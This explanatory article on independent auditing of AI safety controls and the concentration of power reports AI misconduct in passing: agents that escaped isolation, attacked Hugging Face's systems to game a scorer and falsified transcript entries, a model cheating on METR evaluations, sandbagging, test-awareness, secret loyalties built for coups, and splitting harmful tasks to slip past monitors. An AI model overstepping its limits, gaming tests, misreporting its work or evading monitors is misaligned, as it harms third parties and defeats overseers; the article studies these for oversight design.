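# Independent Verification of AI Safety Controls and the Centralisation of Power

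## What is independent verification of AI safety controls?

Independent verification of AI safety controls means having an organisation other than the developer check whether the developer's safety claims are true. The developer is the company that builds the AI system. A safety control is any measure meant to prevent or detect harm from that system, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users do with it, limiting who has access, or keeping a procedure for shutting it down. The outside organisation, or verifier, may call itself an auditor, evaluator or assessor.

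Independent verification of AI safety controls is new and mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in which they pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no law at the time required them to. Verification takes some power away from the developer, which can no longer just vouch for itself. That power passes to someone else, perhaps the verifier or whoever chooses or licenses the verifier.

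### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer says that its model refuses requests for help with biological weapons, and that its monitor catches attempts to get round the refusal. Anyone can type in a dangerous question and see the model decline, but that shows little about how it would respond to other phrasings, and nothing about the monitor, which outsiders can't see. A verifier needs access to the model itself, the test results, the monitoring records and the staff.

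The verifier must query the version of the model that customers use, with every control switched on. It also needs a "helpful-only" version, without the refusal training. Otherwise, a verifier who gets no useful answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. Verifiers also risk what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls an abstraction error, a correct finding about one part that misleads about the whole. Developers run many models at once, including previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The flagship model may refuse every request it should while one of these does not. The same model can also behave differently after an engineer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool.

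The test results must include the questions, scoring rules and logs as well as the headline percentage, so that the verifier can rerun a sample and check whether the developer reported only its best runs. The monitoring records should show what the monitor flagged and how people responded. The verifier should also try to evade the monitor, for example by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and sending them from several accounts. Academic researchers demonstrated this method, and investigators later found it in real use. A verifier cannot test the monitor from a privileged account that the monitor ignores.

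Staff can explain what the documents leave out, such as who can switch the monitor off and whether anyone has done so to meet a deadline. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI's own list of what its embedded assessors (verifiers' staff working inside the company) may see is much the same. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the list includes saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and talks with researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs".

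### Five roles

Before anyone can check the claim about biological weapons, somebody has to decide what counts as refusing, including whether declining 99 requests in 100 is good enough. Setting that standard is a different role from checking, though people often confuse the two. There are five roles in all: building the system, setting the standard, checking the system against it, approving the checkers, and acting on the result.

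A verifier can check a developer against the law, industry practice or the developer's own policies. The last option can be very weak. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which a verifier could confirm without making anyone safer. Miles Brundage, the lead author, who spent seven years at OpenAI, told Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that the companies "kind of write their own rules". They may continue to do so jointly. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. This body would both set the standards and check whether models meet them, and its founders would be the companies that build the systems.

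Accreditation, or approving the verifiers, is the role that outsiders notice least. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a verifier's credentials. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors in the United States. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" about the White House deal. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

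A regulator may act on the result by fining the developer, an insurer by raising its premium, a customer by declining to buy, or the developer itself by delaying a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, doubts that testing achieves much unless someone acts on the result. She says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

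The dispute about power is about who holds each of these roles, and especially whether one organisation holds several. A verifier that only checks controls and publishes its findings can do little more than embarrass a developer. If it also writes the standard and can block a release, it decides which AI systems reach the public. A developer that writes the standard, picks the verifier and decides how to respond to the findings gives up very little power by agreeing to verification. In financial auditing, private firms check the accounts, while public authorities set the rules and punish negligent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division of roles for AI.

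### Kinds of check and kinds of checker

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Evaluators usually pose questions or scenarios and score the responses. An audit is a structured check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. It may include evaluations, but it also covers things that testing a model cannot show. For example, an evaluation might show that a model declined 2,000 requests about pathogens, but an auditor would also want to know whether the company would have held back the release if the model had not declined them. Certification is a formal statement that a product or an organisation meets a standard, so that others can rely on it without reading the evidence. AI systems change so often that a certificate can be out of date within weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse or drop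 a grade when the system changes materially.

Checks also differ by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the developer examines itself, for example through an internal audit department. A second-party check is done by an organisation with its own stake in the outcome, typically a customer inspecting a supplier. A third-party check is done by someone who is neither the developer nor such an organisation. Some cases are hard to classify. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's publicly released models and published the results. Each company was external to the other but, as a rival, was hardly a neutral third party.

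Today's verifiers are mainly non-profits, commercial firms and government institutes. Non-profits include Transluce, METR, which studies what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests their knowledge of biology. Commercial firms include Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic has hired to place evaluators inside the company, and Schellman, which came to AI from cybersecurity assessment. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. AVERI, which Brundage founded in January 2026, is mainly a think tank on standards and incentives for auditing, though Brundage mentions plans for some pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*.

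### The AI Assurance Levels

Two verifiers can both report that they found no problem, even if one spent a week sending questions to a model and the other spent a year inside the company. These reports don't justify the same confidence, so Brundage and his 47 co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a reader can place in a finding. The levels do not grade the developer, and a verifier could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's controls are very poor.

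| Level | Length and rough cost | What the verifier can see | What could still escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Outputs of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; incident history; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
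| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; training data; safety-related internal messages; any process or decision the verifier chooses | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspection and short-notice visits by several separate teams | Wholly new methods of evasion |

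Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost estimates. The main difference between the levels is that from AAL-3 upwards the verifier also looks for lies, while up to AAL-2 it looks only for mistakes and carelessness and assumes that the developer is not lying.

For the earlier claim about biological weapons, a verifier at AAL-1 could report that three weeks of probing got no usable help from the model. But it would be taking the developer's word that customers get the same model and that the monitor works as described. Some current work falls short of even that. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

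At AAL-2, the verifier would repeat some of the developer's own tests, use statistical comparison to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, and ask staff whether they followed the release checklist. That could expose cherry-picked results or a monitor whose alerts nobody reads. It would not reveal a secret second model that lacked refusal training. An AAL-3 verifier could probably find such a model if it had reliable accounts of how the company had used its computing power, because training a large model takes a lot of it. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the developer will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" assurance, and one use they have in mind is an agreement between the United States and China.

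They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They regard AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. In January 2026 they guessed that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if heavy investment began soon.

The first obstacle is completeness. To rule out deception, a verifier must know that it has seen everything that matters, but some of the most dangerous acts leave very little trace. An employee can disable a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. The second obstacle is that a finding has to stay true after the verifier makes it. This requires either automatic detection of changes, which nobody has yet built at the necessary scale, or people on site with the access of an ordinary employee,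 as US regulators have at nuclear plants and the largest banks. The third obstacle is secrecy, because the information that would convince a sceptic is often what a thief or a foreign government would most want. Researchers have run evaluations in which neither side reveals its secrets to the other, but only on small models that no customer uses.

The levels are a proposal, and some of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have more work if developers adopted it. That is a reason for caution about the recommendation to audit more. It matters less for the account of what each level would miss, because that account describes weaknesses in the checks that verifiers now perform.

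### Who could gain power

A verifier is independent if it has no ties of money, ownership, career or control that could sway its findings. Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, or of some other party, instead of the public's. Brundage and colleagues want safeguards against capture by the AI industry, by the auditing industry and by any single government.

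Power is centralised when decisions that affect many people shift to fewer actors who are harder to replace or overrule. The number of actors is not enough to determine whether this has happened, because a single verifier whose verdict a court can overturn may hold less power than three whose verdicts are final. Independent verification can also centralise power. A verifier with sole authority to approve releases would be a new centre of power even if it were honest, whereas one captured by the developer may leave power with the developer.

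Four parties could gain from verification. The verifier gains when others need its approval to proceed, and it may also learn from the confidential material of several competing developers. Large developers gain if the expense of verification is a greater burden for their smaller rivals. At the estimated prices, an AAL-2 audit is a minor expense for a frontier company but a serious one for a start-up. A paper that Bogen co-wrote for the Center for Democracy & Technology in September 2026 warns of "regulatory moats", or rules that keep newcomers out, according to Broadband Breakfast.

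A state that licenses verifiers can influence every developer without inspecting any of them, because it can refuse or withdraw the licence of a verifier whose findings it dislikes. Brundage and colleagues prefer private verifiers partly because they expect them to conduct fewer politically motivated investigations. They would also let several governments appoint and remove the board members of the accrediting body. In the United States, three state legislatures have prepared the ground for outside audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

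The remaining party, the developer that picks its own verifier, gains public credibility while keeping control over what the verifier examines. A small developer can do this as easily as a large one. When OpenAI announced its four outside assessors in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that in many cases the company approves the members of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI replied to similar criticism that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The criticism and the reply can both be true, but as long as developers are free to refuse access, the developer's gain is the one that needs no new law or licence.

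## Why have someone other than the developer check?

A developer knows more about its AI systems than anyone else, gains if people believe those systems are safe, and cannot publish all of its evidence. The case for outside verification depends on all three of these facts. People could reasonably take the developer's word if it had nothing to gain, and they could check the evidence themselves if it could publish everything.

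### Knowledge, incentive and secrecy

The developer holds the training data, test logs, incident records and models it never releases. Brundage and colleagues point out that published test results rarely give the exact test conditions or show whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They expect public information to become less adequate over time, because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use and may publish less about risks to avoid helping criminals.

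The developer can still miss things, because people who have built a system together tend to share assumptions about how it could fail. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation" and blind spots. It gives the example of the launch of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI staff first tried to make the models as dangerous as they could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Outside reviewers then studied the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its procedure on their advice, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their other suggestions.

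A developer's incentives can bias its safety tests even if nobody lies. A safety test involves many judgement calls, such as which questions to ask, how many attempts to allow and how to score an ambiguous answer. Staff with a release date to meet can settle each of these in favour of release and believe they are being fair. Brundage and colleagues also describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Competition makes this worse, because a careful developer pays for its controls while a careless rival can make the same claim while spending less. Customers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to pay more for the careful one, a problem that economists call adverse selection.

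Publishing more would help, but even an honest developer can't prove its honesty by publishing everything, because some details are dangerous to release. A full account of how it tests its models for knowledge of biological weapons could help someone make such a weapon, and a full description of a monitor would help people evade it.

A developer's public statement that its controls work is weak evidence if most developers with faulty controls would say the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks a developer's controls are equally likely to work or not. Of every 100 developers with working controls, 95 would announce that their controls work, and of every 100 with faulty controls, 90 would announce the same. The announcement should raise the reader's confidence only from 50 per cent to about 51. Now suppose that a verifier examines the confidential evidence and passes 90 of every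 100 developers with working controls, but only 30 of every 100 with faulty controls. A pass should raise the reader's confidence from 50 per cent to 75, even though the reader never sees the evidence.

In the autumn of 2026, METR, an outside research group, examined evidence at Anthropic that the public could not see. It wanted to know how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the development of its next models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. It also compared the risk report that Anthropic had published in August with a private version, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In a comment about her METR colleagues' findings, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's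 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but he accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check. Readers still have to trust someone, and they are better off trusting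 METR than Anthropic to the extent that METR has less to gain from the answer. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

### Verification as a limit on power

If nobody outside a developer can check its systems, its leaders alone decide how much risk is acceptable, including risk to people who have never used its products. Many people would hesitate to give a private company that power, even if it were always truthful.

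Verification can limit the power of a developer's leaders even when the verifier has no right to block a release. Suppose the leaders learn that their monitor misses a fifth of attempted misuse, and decide to release the model anyway. Without a verifier, people outside the company may never know about that choice. If a verifier reports the figure, the leaders still decide, but regulators, insurers and customers can respond.

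An outside check is needed most when the danger comes from the developer's own leaders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. A coup has traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could stop it if enough of them refused. AI systems that could do these people's jobs would remove that obstacle.

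One route Davidson and colleagues describe is a secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its users, or the government that bought it, but would act for a few people when it mattered. A senior person at the developer could have the loyalty built in. If the company then used its AI systems to develop their successors, the successors could inherit the loyalty and might eventually run parts of an army. Davidson and colleagues argue mainly from scenarios because they are writing about future systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyberattack.

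They recommend auditing systems for such loyalties. A developer's internal audit would be least convincing here, because the auditors might report to the person they were supposed to catch. An outside verifier would also find the job hard, because a disloyal system could behave perfectly in every test and act only in a situation that no tester had thought to create. The verifier would therefore also need to examine the training data, the code and the records of who changed them. Because someone might be lying, this would take an audit at AAL-3 or above, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible. Even then, the audit would offer no protection if the verifier reported only to a chief executive who had ordered the loyalty.

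### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual safety restrictions, and to the model's raw written reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

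The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
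| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given; METR considers its tasks unreliable at this length |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. A developer reporting on its own model could have published only the figure that suited it. By publishing all three, METR showed readers that the result depended on a scoring choice.

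METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, and that it fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

METR also judged OpenAI's ability to notice misbehaviour. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company in which the model cheated or hid its actions. METR found this somewhat reassuring, since monitoring that catches these incidents might also catch worse ones. But it warned that a future model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators could not rule this out with a traditional test before release, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

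OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says the informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Such approval was a normal requirement for OpenAI. Contract excerpts it published in 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publication, although some later agreements with verifiers set different terms.

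### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. Outsiders could not have learned how that model behaved by testing OpenAI's public products.

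OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but returned twice in August and spent six days there in total. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. It describes how about 1,200 AI agents (copies of a model carrying out long tasks with software tools) found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. They seem to have attacked mainly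 to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing mark anyway.

The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning, found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries the agents had falsified. The falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious trials, but the researchers might have missed a more skilful one. A verifier who relies on a system's own records has to allow for that possibility.

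The return visits greatly improved the evidence. The researchers first had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they reported that this selection might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 from a broader search. The researchers then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their data, and estimated from the results that these agents accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Someone with only the developer's published account could not make this check.

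Wijk and colleagues also agreed with OpenAI not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how badly the attack had compromised security, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. They established a great deal about what the agents did but did not verify any of OpenAI's safety controls. They also could not run the internal research model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. By METR's own standards, this was a limited investigation. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough one would require being able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents.

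The researchers also had far more material than three people could read in six days, with many transcripts running to millions of words or word fragments. They gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote, in a post that Mother Jones quotes, that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them about it. They spot-checked what they could, and say that they could not have completed the investigation in the time without AI. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of the agents' motives, which depends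 more on the AI's reading of the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues add that they knew a report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Since OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to let METR in, these cases are also weak evidence of what a verifier would find at a developer that did not want one.

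### When a pass misleads

Many researchers doubt that safety tests predict how an AI system will behave in use. If the tests don't, a pass from an independent body could do harm, because people tend to discount a company's claim that its own product is safe but may trust the same claim from an independent body and take fewer precautions.

There is good evidence that test results can be unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. It cites error-prone models that scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable ones, and experiments in which models deliberately underperformed. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The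 problem may grow as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can change with the format of the questions and the software around the model, and that some models are about ten times as sensitive to these changes as others. A good result for the model alone therefore does not show that a product a customer builds with it is safe. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for treating a result from a narrow test as evidence of general safety, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

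In the earlier example, this mistake makes the reader overconfident. A reader who believes that faulty systems pass only 30 times in 100 will be 75 per cent confident after a pass. If faulty systems really pass 80 times in 100, a pass is weak evidence, and the reader should be only about 53 per cent confident.

The usual reply is that a check with stated limits is still better than an unchecked claim. The developer's own tests have the same weaknesses, so dropping the outside check would not avoid them. Bad results are also more informative than good ones, since one dangerous answer proves that a model does not always refuse, even if it has refused a hundred times before. An outsider has less reason than the developer to overlook that answer.

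METR (2026) clearly stated the limits of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. In its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, METR explains that it was not checking whether the company had complied with any threshold in its own policies. METR also did not assess whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it reliably does what people intend. A careful reader could therefore learn something about the model's abilities without taking the evaluation as proof that the model is safe.

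A verifier can also audit the company's practices, which doesn't depend on predicting a model's behaviour. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues for such audits in one of its counterarguments to Google DeepMind's case that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or secretly pursue goals of its own. The counterargument is that test results alone cannot justify releasing a system capable of severe harm, because they go out of date as models change and give no assurance that a company will keep up its oversight when weakening it would save money.

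The reply fails if the stated limits don't reach the people who rely on the result. A hospital manager who hears only that independent experts tested a model may assume they tested it for hospital use. The reply also fails if the verifier doesn't know the limits. METR can disclose that it had ten days, but it can't disclose that a model behaved well only because the model recognised the test, unless METR notices this. And if a dangerous model passes as often as a safe one, a pass is no evidence of safety, however carefully the verifier words the result.

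Even a fairly informative test can make people less safe if developers drop other precautions once a model passes. Suppose a developer would normally release a new model to a thousand customers first and monitor it for a month, but releases it to everyone immediately because it passed an outside test. If the test missed a fault that the month of monitoring would have caught, the public would have been better off with the developer's unchecked claim and the slower release.

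## What power does a verifier hold, and can it become concentrated?

A verifier can influence a release without authority over it, as when a developer skips a month of monitoring because an outside test went well. Its power is greatest when the law requires the check, the developer cannot use another verifier, and nobody can overturn the result. A verifier that only gives advice has much less power, because the developer can ignore it.

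### What a verifier can do

Suppose a law barred developers from releasing a frontier model until one approved verifier had passed it, with no right of appeal. The verifier could keep a model off the market by failing it or by being slow. A developer might lose its lead over a rival during a three-month delay and would have no finding to dispute.

Verifiers in the United States are a long way from being able to block an AI release on their own. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) summarises eight US laws and bills on AI auditors and independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government designates to assess AI systems. None of the provisions it lists would give a verifier this power. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an outside audit every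 year from 2028. California will designate IVOs but does not require any developer to use one.

A verifier could also have the power to block government action. Anthropic has suggested a draft bill to Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If a private verifier carried out that evaluation, it could keep the government from acting by finding no such risk.

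A right of appeal would weaken either kind of block. Kalkar and colleagues would let a developer dispute a technical finding before a panel of other designated verifiers that took no part in the original check. But the panel requires enough other qualified verifiers, so if there is only one verifier, probably nobody could effectively overrule it.

Deciding what counts as safe is a less visible power. Even when a legislature sets the standard, the verifier has to turn it into questions and scores. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much one scoring choice can change a result. Some laws would leave the verifier more discretion than others. Connecticut's pilot programme uses risk standards set by the state, while a bill in Ohio would license verifiers to assess whatever risks they choose. Kalkar and colleagues think verifiers should not decide which risks call for regulation.

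If every developer has to pass the same verifier's tests, developers will build their models to pass those tests. A verifier that tests whether models help with weapons, but never whether they treat job applicants unfairly, would lead developers to spend more on the first problem than on the second. If there were several verifiers, a developer that thought one verifier's test was pointless could use another verifier. A verifier has the least power over a developer's priorities when the developer chooses which of its claims the verifier will examine.

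A verifier that works with several rivals also learns their secrets, such as their training methods, failed tests and release plans. It may learn as much in an advisory role as it would with legal authority to block releases. Even an honest verifier could pass on these secrets, because someone who has seen how one company solved a problem can't forget the solution when a rival asks for comments on the same problem.

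A developer that bought a verifier could acquire the secrets its staff had learned at competing companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Kalkar and colleagues suggest enforceable confidentiality agreements, controlled rooms or systems that restrict copying, and loss of designation for verifiers that mishandle information. These measures reduce a verifier's power without making it less useful, as long as the developer cannot use them to suppress a finding.

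Verifiers can also affect a developer's reputation and its ability to raise money. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give assurance to investors and insurers as well as to policymakers. An unfavourable report could then raise a developer's costs even if no regulator read it. This power is strongest when only one verifier has seen the evidence, because investors then have no second opinion. It is weak when the people who could act on the findings don't. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new evaluations inside companies "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

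Finally, the law can attach protection or penalties to a verifier's finding. In Connecticut, a company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This is a limited safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a party that meets stated conditions. The programme is voluntary, but a company without a pass could look careless in court if its competitors all had one, and the pressure to take part grows as the protection becomes more valuable.

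A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Small verifiers may need this protection, since one large claim could put them out of business. But people harmed after a careless pass could not sue the verifier, so outsiders would lose one of the few ways to challenge its work.

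### The power to switch a system off

A verifier that could switch off an AI system already in use would have more power than one that could only block releases, because it could take away a system people depend on. If a hospital, a bank and a tax office all ran on the same model, one decision could stop all three. The threat of a shutdown might be enough to win concessions from a developer or a government.

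When a verifier reports a danger, a regulator, a court or the developer normally has to agree before anything happens, and any of them may notice a mistake. A verifier with a shutdown switch could act without persuading any of them, so a mistake might be noticed only after the shutdown. Anyone who stole the verifier's credentials could also use the switch.

This power would grow as AI systems did more of a country's essential work. In the coup scenarios Davidson and colleagues describe, AI systems have replaced many soldiers and officials. Whoever could switch those systems off could disarm a government, or disable only one side's systems in a dispute.

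There is still a case for being able to stop a system quickly. Once AI agents are attacking another company's computers, waiting weeks for a court may do more harm than a mistaken shutdown. As a compromise, the verifier could raise the alarm and a public authority could order a pause, which would end after two days unless a court extended it. No single organisation could then both declare a danger and shut the system down for as long as it liked. None of the provisions Kalkar and colleagues list gives a verifier any means of shutting a system down.

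### Why there may be few verifiers

Kalkar and colleagues say that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and that this group overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials also say the research community has always been small and close-knit. A new verifier therefore has to compete for staff with established verifiers and with companies that have far more money.

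Verification also has high fixed costs. A verifier that handles unreleased models needs secure premises, protected computers and staff who have passed security checks, whether it examines one developer or several. If these cost $2 million a year, a verifier that did five audits a year would need to recover only $400,000 from each, while a verifier that did one would need to recover the full amount from it. An established verifier with more clients could therefore charge less than a newcomer for equally careful work.

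Government institutes face a similar problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the infrastructure needed to run it, such as computing power, data, funding and access to models. The paper applies this distinction to 12 African evaluation projects and finds that evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

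Adan and colleagues then looked at three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models, though they point out that this doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the test by itself. A test can therefore have many participants while a few of them control how it is carried out.

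Developers have their own reasons to admit few outsiders, since each additional verifier means more people who could leak a secret and more staff time spent answering questions. A developer that has vetted one organisation and seen it keep confidential material safe has little reason to start again with another. As long as developers decide who gets access, this caution favours the verifiers they already know.

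A recognised name also gives an evaluator a large advantage in a field without credentials. Kalkar and colleagues say that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist yet, so a capable newcomer can't prove its competence with a certificate. Investors and journalists who can't judge the quality of a test will look at who ran it. Evaluators with access produce well-known reports, which help them obtain money and further access. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

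A narrow market is not inevitable. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, has grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding. Large firms such as Accenture and Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies, which gives them a reason to seek other verifiers. But the firms best able to pay for secure premises and specialist staff are already large, so even with new entrants, the market could still end up with only a few major verifiers, as happened in financial auditing.

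### The same names at different developers

METR has previously worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It is now one of OpenAI's four new assessors and has six researchers working inside Anthropic. Much of what outsiders know about the two developers' unreleased systems therefore comes from one organisation.

The same organisations also recur over time. In an answer published in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI names the US and UK government institutes, METR and Apollo Research as its outside testers, and gives examples from o1, a model it released in 2024. Two years later, METR and Apollo made up half of OpenAI's group of four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming, and on how models behave when they know someone is testing them.

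Repeated work has benefits because a verifier that has tested earlier models knows better where to look. Anthropic's choice of Accenture shows that a developer can also bring in a different kind of firm. Evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic is not enough to determine how concentrated verification is across the industry, but it shows that a few organisations already have an unusual amount of access.

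### Measuring concentration

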